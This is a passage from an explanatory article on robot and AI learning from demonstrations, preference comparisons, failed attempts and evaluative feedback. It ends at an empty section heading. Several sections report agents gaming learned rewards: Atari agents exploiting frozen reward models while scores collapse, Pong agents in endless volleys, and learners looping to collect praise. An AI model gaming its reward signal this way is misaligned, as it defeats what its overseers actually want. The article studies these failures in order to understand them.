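The older argument multiplies the error at one step by T twice, first to get the chance that the trip goes wrong somewhere, and again to account for the loss over the steps that follow. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the trip goes wrong directly. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The robot's trip and the expert's trip are then the same until the first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere doesn't depend on which of them is driving. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to control that chance.

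With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded trips, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between, and R is the largest total reward a trip can bring. The length of the trip matters only through R. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this for every set of policies, even if it can question the expert in every round.

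The result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do. If it learns a separate policy for each step, DAgger can still do better. If the expert's actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², and in the worst case questioning the expert does not prevent this.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to copy expert networks. In a walking simulation and the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards scaled so that longer episodes were not worth more, the gap between the copy's performance and the expert's did not grow with episode length. The gap did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complex expert.

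In that experiment the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so in principle it could copy the expert exactly. A household robot usually can't copy its owner exactly. She may react to things its camera misses, and then no policy available to the robot reproduces her steering. The linear kart controller probably couldn't copy its expert exactly either, which may be part of why DAgger helped it so much.

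Foster and colleagues also constructed tasks in which repeated questioning helps for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. One has two steps, and the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern while the second is simple. A learner with only recordings of the expert has to master the complicated pattern. A learner using DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn from the expert how to recover at the second.

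In another construction by Foster and colleagues, the expert can also give the value of every alternative action, which tells the learner how much worse each one would be. Adding these values to fixed recordings does not help, and neither does repeatedly asking for the right action without them. But a learner that receives the values for the states it reaches itself needs only a few episodes. They admit that their constructions are somewhat contrived, but this one proves that information about bad actions and repeated rounds can work well together even when each is of little use alone.

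### Continuous actions

A robot that chooses between "left" and "right" can copy its teacher exactly, but one that chooses a steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this can make the problem much worse. In some tasks, the error during execution is exponentially larger, as a function of T, than the error on the recordings. This can happen even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself and the expert's behaviour is smooth and predictable. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a simple, smooth policy, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice in the environment.

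The proof uses two possible worlds, each with an expert who keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings don't contain enough information for the learner to identify which world it is in. Both worlds settle down if left alone, so the learner could safely do nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. Any policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of the two worlds, and small errors there grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, random actions and no action at all produced larger errors at first, but both eventually did better than every learned policy.

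Some ways around this result do not need a second round of teaching. Simchowitz and colleagues show that cloning works if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough, and that more complex policies can escape the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for two common practices. One is action chunking, in which the robot carries out a short sequence of actions before using its sensors to choose the next sequence. This works when the system settles by itself, because the robot reacts less often to its own small errors and so has fewer chances to amplify them.

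The second practice is to add random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstration, so that the recordings show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. On a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that enough noise worked about as well as more advanced iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, methods such as DAgger sometimes did worse, partly because the learned policies that gathered the data performed poorly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in the setting they analyse, near-optimal imitation does not require repeated interaction with the expert.

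So a policy needs examples of recovery, and repeated rounds are only one way to get them. Another is to add noise to the expert's actions, but the guarantee for this method assumes that the expert can recover from the disturbances, and the noise only explores the area around the expert's path. If someone nudged the owner's joystick now and then, the robot would learn to return from the edge of the rug, but not what to do if it ended up in the kitchen. The nudges might also spill the water.

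### The comparison loop

An agent that learns from comparisons has no human demonstration to stay close to. It starts by behaving more or less at random, and as it improves it reaches situations that neither it nor the person has seen before. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the person therefore keeps comparing clips of the agent's latest behaviour while it trains on the predicted reward, and the program keeps refitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

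The fitting step uses the two-option choice model. Suppose the reward model gives one clip a total of 2 and another a total of 1, so it predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first. If the person does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person prefers the second clip, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training lowers the first clip's score relative to the second's. The agent then gets less reward for the first kind of behaviour and tries something else, and the next clips come from this new behaviour.

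The person answers questions most often at the start, when the reward model has learned the least. The rate of questions roughly halves each time the number of steps doubles. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked the person about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random. Across a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons from a person nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

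They then tested whether the timing of the comparisons mattered by gathering all of them at the beginning of training. A program labeled the comparisons using the true reward, so human error played no part. The agents performed poorly. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so a reward model trained only on early clips presumably learns much more about losing points than about winning them. With comparisons throughout training, a rater could have marked the long volleys as worse than a winning shot.

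### Freezing the reward model

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations. The agent first learned to copy recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari games. The reward model then learned from 500 comparisons of the agent's first clips and up to 6,300 more over 50 million steps of training, with new comparisons added every 100,000 steps. A program labeled the comparisons from the game score in most runs, and contractors labeled them in the rest.

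The comparisons improved on imitation alone in seven of nine games according to the abstract, and in every game except Private Eye according to the results section. The gain was clearest where the demonstrator played badly. In Pong, the demonstrator averaged −8, a clear loss, and the agent reached 19. Demonstrations were still valuable, because agents trained without them made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where random exploration rarely finds any reward.

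In Private Eye, comparisons badly damaged what the agent had learned by imitation unless the program also created comparisons that ranked a clip from the demonstrations above one of the agent's early clips. These added comparisons marked the agent's behaviour as worse without taking more of the annotator's time.

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward climbed steeply as the agents found loopholes in the reward model, while the actual game score collapsed.

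The frozen models had learned from comparisons of the first agent's behaviour, and the second agent found loopholes that those comparisons did not cover. A shortage of labels is unlikely to explain this, because the models had a full run of comparisons to learn from. When training continues in rounds, an annotator can mark such behaviour as worse once it starts to appear in the clips. Annotators can't object to a loophole before some agent has found it, so this negative feedback depends on repeated rounds.

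Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they had frozen the feedback. With continuing feedback, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but only temporarily. This is good evidence that repetition helps when the labels are right. In the Pong and Breakout runs with human annotators, the annotators gave feedback throughout training but cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. More rounds did not help because the annotators repeated the same error of judgement.

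### Repeated training of language models

These results are older and come from small networks and video games, but developers of language models face the same choice between a fixed batch of judgements and repeated rounds. Comparisons of the two usually involve direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without first training a separate reward model. Standard DPO is offline, meaning the pairs are fixed before training starts.

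The pairs can come from any model, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts as an advantage of DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the drawback. As training proceeds, the model's own answers come to look nothing like those in the pairs, so training goes on comparing answers that the model would no longer give. Online DPO replaces the pairs as it goes:

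1. The current model writes several answers to each question.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. The program trains the language model on these new pairs and starts again.

The benefit of additional rounds varies. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method that learns from which answers beat which others, on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B Instruct. After adjusting for answer length, a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's about 6.8% of the time before training, 7.05% after three passes of offline DPO, and 18.44% after three rounds of the iterative method. This percentage rose in every round, as it did for Llama 3.1.

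The gap is large, but offline DPO hardly improved the model here, so the iterative method was compared with a weak baseline. The results were also less clear when the comparison answers came from an older version of GPT-4. The adjusted win rate fell from 38.67% after the second round to 38.20% after the third, and the unadjusted rate fell from 40.17% to 37.85%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so these drops could reflect a real limit or just noise.

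Other comparisons favour repetition. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies that suggest online training often gives better results, but argues that offline methods still deserve attention. In experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), iterative DPO consistently beat the offline version, but it used a lot of resources because the program had to generate and label new answers repeatedly. The paper therefore proposes an offline method intended to capture the same benefit.

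That paper's description of iterative DPO also shows that "iterative" often means something different for language models than it did for Pong. The program first fits a preference model to a fixed set of comparisons, then uses it to evaluate the new answers. If people made those comparisons, they did so only once, before the new answers existed. The language model gets new feedback in every round, but that feedback may still be based only on the original comparisons. The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments also received no new human feedback, and agents learned to exploit some of them.

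The paper reports that the separate preference model rated newly generated answers more accurately than the implicit preferences of a DPO-trained model did. Some of iterative DPO's advantage may therefore come from the better preference model, which an offline method could also use.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines what happens when the reward model does get new labels each round. Overoptimisation means training so hard on a learned reward model that its scores stop reflecting what people want, as happened with the Atari agents. The experiments measured it using a "gold-standard" reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round as the learned reward model came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting the policy from the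 original model every round was the most reliable approach, although it left the policy less room to improve.

The gold standard in that simulation was right by definition, but real labels may be wrong. If they come from users who reward the wrong things, further rounds can make a model worse.

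## Can a teacher demonstrate what to avoid?

A teacher can give the robot recordings of failures before training starts, without waiting for it to make its own mistakes. But a recording labelled "failure" doesn't show which part was wrong. Suppose the cup robot leaves the door, cuts across the rug, catches a wheel on the rug's edge, spills half the water and puts the cup on the table. Most of those steps are fine, and a robot that learned to avoid all of them would never deliver a cup. Researchers call the problem of finding the steps that caused the failure *credit assignment*.

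### Learning from failed attempts

In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) had a robot learn from people who had tried a task and failed. Their short paper from the same year, *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, explains how they decide which parts of the attempts were at fault. They assume that the person is really attempting the task and tries to correct each failure, so the parts on which the failed attempts agree are probably right and the parts on which they differ are probably wrong.

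A robot that copies successful demonstrations can move at their average velocity. For failed demonstrations, Grollman and Billard replace the usual bell curve around the average with one that dips in the middle, so the robot favours velocities close to the person's but not the same. It departs further from them where the person's attempts differ more. If the robot's own attempt fails, it adds that attempt to the data and tries again.

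*Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012) tested this by having a robot flip a foam block onto its end and launch a ball into a basket with a catapult, two tasks that each involved a single direction of movement. Starting from two failed demonstrations, the robot succeeded after an average of 4.2 tries with the block and 6.7 with the ball. On harder simulated tasks with more settings to get right, the approach usually did worse than searching near the person's last attempt. *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* (Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, 2013) had more success with robot ping pong, where people's failed attempts led to faster learning than a random strategy did.

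The agreement rule works better for teaching skills than for teaching prohibitions. If every failed trip crossed the rug in the same place, a robot using the rule would treat that crossing as correct. The robot also needs successful trips for comparison to find out that the rug was the problem.

### Inverse reinforcement learning from failure

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) makes that comparison. It extends a form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, keeping the existing feature weights as "success weights" and adding a second set, the "failure weights". The reward for a feature depends on the sum of its two weights.

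The program repeats the following steps:

1. Find a policy for the current reward and calculate its average feature totals.
2. Raise each success weight if the policy has less of the feature than the successful demonstrations, and lower it if the policy has more.
3. Set each failure weight to (the policy's average − the failures' average) / λ.
4. Make λ smaller, down to a fixed minimum.

If the policy already does less of something than the failures do, the failure weight is negative and pushes the policy to do even less of it. For example, suppose the cup robot has two features, reaching the table and steps on the rug. The failed trips reached the table just as the successful ones did, but they crossed the rug. With λ at 2 and a step size of 0.5 for the success weights, one update looks like this:

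| | Reaching the table | Steps on the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Average in successful trips | 1 | 0 |
| Average in failed trips | 1 | 4 |
| Average under the current policy | 0.8 | 1 |
| Success weight, before → after | 1 → 1.1 | 0 → −0.5 |
| New failure weight | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| New total weight | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The successful trips alone would have put a weight of −0.5 on the rug, and the failures increase the penalty to −2. For the table, the failure weight cancels the gain from the successes. The cancellation is temporary, because the success weight accumulates from round to round while the program recalculates the failure weight each time. If the next policy still reaches the table on 80% of trips but averages only 0.2 steps on the rug, the total weights become 1.1 for the table and −2.5 for the rug. Once the policy always reaches the table, as the failed trips did, the failure weight on the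 table is zero.

A larger λ makes the failures count less. With λ at 20 instead of 2, the first failure weight on the rug would be only −0.15. The failure weights can jump in a single round while the success weights move in small steps, and this difference makes the policy's performance swing back and forth. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a large λ.

The method therefore attributes failure to features rather than to particular moments. It works here because "steps on the rug" is one of the features. If the water had spilled because the arm tilted the cup, and no feature measured tilt, the method would attribute the failure to whatever other features were more common in the failed trips.

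### What the failures added

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated grid, where a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. They wrote one reward function for good behaviour and another for bad behaviour, and generated demonstrations from each. They compared the method with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning from the successes alone, in three cases:

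| Case | Successful demonstrations | Failed demonstrations | Effect of adding the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Run into the obstacle | Better at the good behaviour, about the same at avoiding the bad |
| Overlapping | Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Run into the obstacle and reach the target | Better at the good behaviour, though reaching the target also earned reward under the "bad" function |
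| Complementary | Reach the target, with no regard for the obstacle | Run into the obstacle | Better at both |

The complementary case is closest to the rug problem, because the successful demonstrations don't show how to treat the obstacle and the failed ones supply that information. It was the only case in which the failed demonstrations clearly helped the robot avoid the bad behaviour.

Even in the contrasting case, the failures made the learned reward dip around the obstacle, as the true reward did. Without them, the learned reward was flat there, which would give the robot no reason to avoid the obstacle on a new route. The advantage in this case also persisted when the researchers increased the starting positions for the successful demonstrations from 5 to 2,000 and kept 5 for the failures.

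The researchers then used data from a telepresence robot, which lets a remote user move around and talk to people. In 47 recordings, an expert drove the robot towards one person while avoiding another who was standing or walking. For safety, the researchers produced the 59 failures in a simulator, by deliberately making the robot run into people, follow them or stand next to them.

Once again, adding the failures improved the good behaviour but did not help the robot avoid the bad behaviour. Shiarlis and colleagues suggest that imitating the good driving was enough to avoid the bad driving in this setting. The evidence is also less direct than "real data" implies, because nobody knew the drivers' true rewards. The researchers used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer one reward function from the good recordings and one from the bad. They treated both as the true rewards, generated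 new demonstrations from them and scored the policies against them. They had not yet run a learned policy on the robot.

In all these tests, the failures came from someone or something pursuing a bad goal. The record is more confusing when a person tries to do a task well and fails.

### Failing on purpose

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Choi and Oh (2016) distinguish failed attempts from demonstrations of what not to do. They prefer the latter because a failed attempt may contain plenty of desirable behaviour. Each demonstrator has a "proficiency" between −1 and +1, where +1 is an expert and −1 is someone who pursues the exact opposite of the expert's reward.

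In simulated grids, 160 demonstrations, 30% of them negative, produced a policy that fell 0.12 short of the best possible score. A similar method with 320 positive demonstrations fell 0.17 short. With 640 demonstrations, both fell 0.08 short, so the negative examples helped mainly when demonstrations were scarce. But a perfectly opposite demonstrator is hard to find outside a simulation. An owner who demonstrates a spill on the rug wants the robot to do the opposite there, but she probably still wants it to reach the table.

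*Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) uses both deliberate bad examples and failed attempts as negative demonstrations. The method measures how much time each demonstration spends in each state, ignoring the order of the states. It adds the times from positive demonstrations, subtracts those from negative ones, and steers the robot to divide its time among the states in the resulting proportions. With only negative demonstrations, it subtracts their times from an even spread over all states.

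Subtracting a whole failed trip would also make the door and the table less attractive, because the robot spent time there. A teacher can reduce this problem by leaving the good parts out of the demonstration. For a robot that must reach a target without hitting an object, Kalinowska and colleagues suggest a negative demonstration that circles the object and never goes to the target.

The main test of the method used recordings of 24 people from an earlier study, in which each person tried to swing a pole upright on a simulated cart and balance it. For each person, the positive examples were three of the best attempts from the last set of trials, and the negative examples were three failures from the first set. Although the method allows deliberate bad examples, the negative ones in this test were ordinary failed attempts.

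Controllers that learned from both positive and negative examples kept the pole up longer than those that learned from positive ones alone, and longer than the participants had in their own best attempts. But in the example shown for one participant, the positive-only controller learned from only three recordings, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. A controller that learned from three failures alone got the pole upright after about 20 seconds, but Kalinowska and colleagues think learning only from failures would be impractical for most tasks.

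A smaller test kept the number of demonstrations equal. A simulated arm had to wipe a table around an object. With five positive demonstrations, the arm sometimes hit the object. With two negative ones, it rarely hit the object but missed much of the table. With three positive and two negative demonstrations, it had no collisions in ten runs and typically covered the whole area. The negative demonstrations were also about half as long as the positive ones. The test is better evidence that the negative examples themselves helped, though it covers only one simple task.

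### Marking the bad part

A teacher can also say where the mistake is. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), the robot proposes a trajectory, and the person marks the points where it switches between good and bad and labels the segments between them. The owner could label the walk from the door "good", the rug crossing "bad" and the final approach "good".

The method treats every step in a segment as separate evidence. The choice model gives each action a probability based on the total reward the robot could still collect after taking it. This is also the probability that the person will label the action "good", and the probability of a "bad" label is one minus this.

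For instance, suppose a step onto the rug has a 55% chance of being labelled "bad" if the rug is harmless and a 95% chance if it is forbidden. One "bad" label raises the robot's belief that the rug is forbidden from 50% to 63%. If the owner marks a segment of four such steps as bad and the robot counts this as four independent labels, its belief rises to 90%. But she made only one judgement, about the whole segment, so the robot may become too confident.

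A "bad" label usually conveys less than a "good" one. If exactly one of four possible moves is best, labeling a move "good" identifies it, while labeling a move "bad" leaves three candidates. Cui and Niekum therefore expected a rival method to learn more from each round of questions. That method asks the person for the right action in the states where the robot is most uncertain.

In 100 simulated 8-by-8 grids, the rival method learned faster per round at first, but Cui and Niekum's method slowly caught up. Their method did better for the same amount of effort, if placing a mark takes as much effort as demonstrating an action, because an eight-step trajectory needed only about two marks on average. The labels came from a program that knew the true reward, so the experiment does not show how accurately or easily people would place the marks. It also does not isolate the benefit of negative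 labels, because the method used good and bad labels together and chose its questions to be informative.

### Recent work with robots

Failures are common in robot data, but developers often discard failed trajectories or label them only coarsely, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey recommends recording when a failure began, what caused it and how the robot recovered. These details would help with credit assignment but require more work from annotators.

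Simply adding failures to the training data achieves little. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, trained a simulated arm to lift a cube. It succeeded 71.0% of the time when trained on 50 successful demonstrations, and 71.6% when 50 failures were added. The arm learned by ordinary imitation, so it was learning to copy the failures as well as the successes.

Their own method attaches a learned code to each recording and trains the network to attend to different information in successes and failures. When the robot acts, it uses the code from a successful recording that began with a similar scene. This raised the success rate to 77.8%. Using the codes without any failure recordings reached 74.2%, so the failure data added only 3.6 points.

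The choice of failures also mattered. Adding the ten failures most similar to the successes gave a success rate of 79.4%, compared with 71.8% for the ten least similar. Miyamoto and colleagues think that near misses show the robot which small differences matter. This may not hold for prohibitions, where a deliberate walk across the middle of the rug could be more useful than one that only touches the edge.

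Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, used failures that the robot produced itself. They worked with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model builds each movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. Zheng and colleagues added a second component, trained only on failed attempts, which predicts the refinements that lead to failure. The robot then steers away from these predictions with a strength of

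α × (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the refinements that the success and failure components predict. When they point the same way, as they might while the arm is still reaching for an object, the strength is zero. It rises to α when they are at right angles and to 2α when they are opposite. The robot can therefore keep the good beginning of a failed attempt without anyone marking where the failure started.

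The researchers tested the same trained model with and without this steering on a real robot arm picking up a yellow cube. The success rate was 50% without steering and 92% with it, over ten trials at each of five cube positions. Because the training was identical, the difference came from using the failure predictions as a negative signal. About three quarters of the gain came from two positions where the unsteered robot almost always failed, and the experiment covered only one task. In simulation, too much steering lowered the success rate at stacking two cubes, from 84.7% with α at 1 to 76.0% with α at 5.

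Other recent projects also try to find where failed attempts diverge from successful ones. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) penalises a failed trajectory only where it departs from successful strategies. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains a robot to distinguish successes from failures that look similar.

### The price of a failure

Failed demonstrations take the least effort to collect when they already exist. Grollman and Billard point out that reports of robot learning rarely count the time people spend mastering a task before they can demonstrate it well. If a robot can learn from their early failures, some of that practice time becomes useful for teaching. People can also teach tasks they can't yet do themselves, provided their failures aren't catastrophic.

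Producing failures on purpose is riskier. The owner might ruin a rug to show a spill, but nobody should drive a robot into a person to demonstrate a collision. A simulator removes the danger, as it did for Shiarlis and colleagues, but it may not reproduce how people and objects would really behave. The teacher also has to think of each failure in advance. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by letting the robot make its own mistakes, which are more realistic but have to happen somewhere. They did no damage in the simulated tasks, and dropping a cube in a laboratory does little.

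Marking segments can be even safer, because a person can judge a planned path on a screen before the robot follows it. The owner could mark the rug crossing as bad before anything spilled, as long as the robot had proposed that route and the screen showed the rug.

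## What do people mean by a punishment or a "no"?

The owner watches the cup robot roll onto the rug and presses the "bad" button, and the robot records a −1 for that step. The −1 provides the negative signal that the demonstrations lacked and shows roughly where the mistake was, but what the robot learns depends on how it interprets the number.

Researchers call such signals *evaluative feedback* and have interpreted them in at least four ways: as a reward to be maximised, as a sample of the person's approval, as evidence about which action is right, and as a comparison with what the agent usually does. A robot that interprets the signals wrongly can fail even if its owner always presses the right button.

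### A reward to be maximised

The simplest approach is to feed the signal into ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total feedback it can collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, a standard algorithm called Q-learning moves this estimate part of the way towards

f + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where f is the person's signal, γ is the discount factor on later feedback, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum covers the actions a′ available there.

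Adding up later feedback causes the trouble. Suppose the robot is one step from the table, and the owner gives +1 for every step towards it and −0.5 for every step away. Delivering the cup earns 1 and ends the trip. Stepping back and then forward again earns 0.5, and the robot can repeat this indefinitely. With γ at 0.9, going back and forth forever is worth about 2.1, so a robot that maximises feedback never delivers the cup. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The owner could break it by punishing backward steps more harshly, or by saving her praise until the cup is on the table.

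Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) raise another problem in *Social is special*: the lesson wears off when the teacher leaves. If the owner goes on holiday and nobody presses "bad", a robot that is still learning will find out that crossing the rug is no longer penalized. Parents who praise a child for sharing toys hope the child will go on sharing when the parents are out of the room. Ho and colleagues argue that this works because people treat praise as information about what is worth doing, not just as a reward to collect.

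### A prediction of approval

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", avoids the cycle by ignoring later feedback. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe an agent that learns a function Ĥ(s, a) to predict the signal h that the trainer will give for an action. When a signal arrives, the agent compares it with its prediction. If Ĥ is a weighted sum of features, as in their experiments, each weight changes by

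step size × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × the value of that weight's feature.

The agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted signal in its current situation. It doesn't need to look further ahead, because an attentive trainer already considers long-term effects when judging each step. Next to the table, the robot predicts +1 for stepping forward and −0.5 for stepping back, so it steps forward and delivers the cup.

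Punishment also makes a TAMER agent try something new. Suppose the robot predicts 0.4 for stepping onto the rug and 0.3 for going around, so it steps onto the rug, and the owner presses "bad", which counts as −1. With a step size of 0.2 and a single feature that equals 1 for this action, the prediction falls by 0.2 × 1.4 to 0.12, so the robot will go around next time. Knox and Stone found that this produced enough exploration in their tasks, though they note that it may not if there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

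People also need time to react. A trainer can judge each step separately when steps are several seconds apart, but when the agent takes several steps per second, it has to work out which recent actions the signal was about. TAMER divides the credit or blame among them.

In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), agents trained this way cleared an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by their third game. The best agents of the time that learned without a trainer took about ten times as long. This compares how quickly the agents learned, which matters most to an owner who has to watch them.

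### Evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat each signal as a label that says "right" or "wrong". They assume that the person knows the right action but that some labels come out wrong, so a label is correct with probability C. If d is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given situation, the probability that the action is right is

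C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

With no labels, this probability is 50%. If C is 0.8, one "wrong" label lowers it to 20% and two lower it to about 6%. A "right" and a "wrong" cancel out. If C is 0.55, two "wrong" labels only lower it to 40%. If C is 0.5, the labels are random and don't change the probability.

When only one action can be right, evidence against one action makes the others more likely. Suppose the robot can go left, right, or forward onto the rug, and the owner has twice labelled going forward "wrong". With C at 0.8, the probabilities become 3% for forward and 48% for each of the others. The labels almost rule out going forward, but they don't help the robot choose between left and right.

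The agent also learns from an ordinary reward, such as points in a game. It multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those from its own experience and rescales the products to add up to one. The labels therefore have the most influence while the agent's own experience is still inconclusive.

Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program standing in for the teacher. When the program labelled every action correctly, their method beat three others that convert labels into numerical rewards. When the program labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, their method was still the best in Frogger but came third of four in Pac-Man. They also gave their method the true value of C, which a household robot would have to estimate.

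A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, objected that counting labels turns them back into values, which the method is supposed to avoid. The counts are numerical values, but the method never adds the count for one step to the count for the next, so the robot gains nothing by walking in circles.

### A judgement relative to current behaviour

Policy shaping assumes that the right action stays the same, and that the label depends only on whether the agent took it. In 2017, James MacGlashan and colleagues argued that people's feedback also depends on how the agent has been behaving. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats the signal as an estimate of the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in that situation. In its basic form, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters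 by

α × f × the gradient of log π(a|s),

where α is the step size and π(a|s) is the policy's probability for the action the agent took. The gradient is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, so praise makes the action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. For example, suppose the robot is equally likely to cross the rug or go around it, and its policy has one adjustable score for each action. With α at 1, a single −1 lowers the probability of crossing from 50% to 27%.

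Suppose the robot used to drive across the middle of the rug and now only clips a corner, so the owner presses "good". A month later, when the robot normally goes around the rug, it clips the same corner and she presses "bad". In policy shaping, the two labels cancel and the robot is back at 50%. A TAMER agent has to unlearn its old prediction first, although Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards and chose a learning method that could adapt. Under COACH, the two signals are consistent because each compares clipping the corner with the robot's usual behaviour at the time, which had improved by the second press.

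### How people train a dog

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that tested whether people give feedback suited to a learner that maximises it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) includes both experiments and five more.

The participants trained cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right by going up the left side and along the top. It had to stay out of a garden, which covered the four tiles at the bottom right. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each. They responded to each move on a scale that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Together, the dogs made every possible move on the grid,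 so the researchers could add up the feedback a dog would get on any route.

One such route followed the path most of the way, cut down through the garden and returned to the start. A dog taking it earned +1.20 on average without reaching the house. The researchers also asked participants whether a dog would accept various mixtures of scolding and praise. Based on those answers, 36 of the 39 participants had given feedback that made at least one loop worthwhile for the dog.

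Participants might have thought of a shock as an incentive and of scolding as a message. To check whether this difference affected their feedback, the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half used a scale with only physical responses, such as a tap or a biscuit, and half used a scale with only spoken ones. The two groups gave similar feedback, and about nine in ten people in each group gave feedback that made some loop of actions worth repeating.

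The feedback followed two main patterns. Fifteen of the original 39 people praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, which suits a learner that treats feedback as evidence about the right action. Another 16 praised almost any move onto the path, including moves away from the house. These people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. But if walking forwards and backwards earn the same praise, TAMER and policy shaping can't learn from it to prefer forwards, so this feedback would cause problems for them as well as for a reward maximiser.

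Researchers also tested whether people correct the problem as training goes on. In this experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to improve whatever feedback it received, then to walk the loop through the garden on the last day. People still gave the loop +0.67 on average. Another 41 people saw seven days of perfect behaviour before the loop, and they gave it only +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero.

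Praise for correct steps on the path also faded, but it was still about 0.4 after those seven perfect days. If people judged steps only against the dog's current behaviour, they would have stopped praising the ones it now took every time, but if they judged only whether a step was correct, their praise would not have faded. They seem to do some of both, so neither COACH nor policy shaping describes them exactly.

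The last three experiments, with 180 people in each, used learners that responded to the feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised feedback, and two treated it as evidence about the behaviour the trainer wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but had much more success teaching the two evidence-based learners to enter the house. The others often walked back and forth collecting praise. A simulated teacher had already taught all six algorithms the task by punishing wrong turns and giving praise only for reaching the house.

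The participants did not give less praise to learners that exploited it. In one experiment, they gave slightly more praise to the learners that were best at planning how to collect it. The results were much the same in a version that replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had muddy feet and had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

The evidence that people use praise and punishment to communicate is strong for this kind of task. But the participants knew that the dogs and the boy were not real, and they had only ten short days with the learners that responded to their feedback. Since praise faded with a well-behaved dog, some participants might eventually have broken the loops. Ho and colleagues also did not test TAMER or COACH, so the experiments count against maximising feedback but do not show which alternative is best.

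### What silence means

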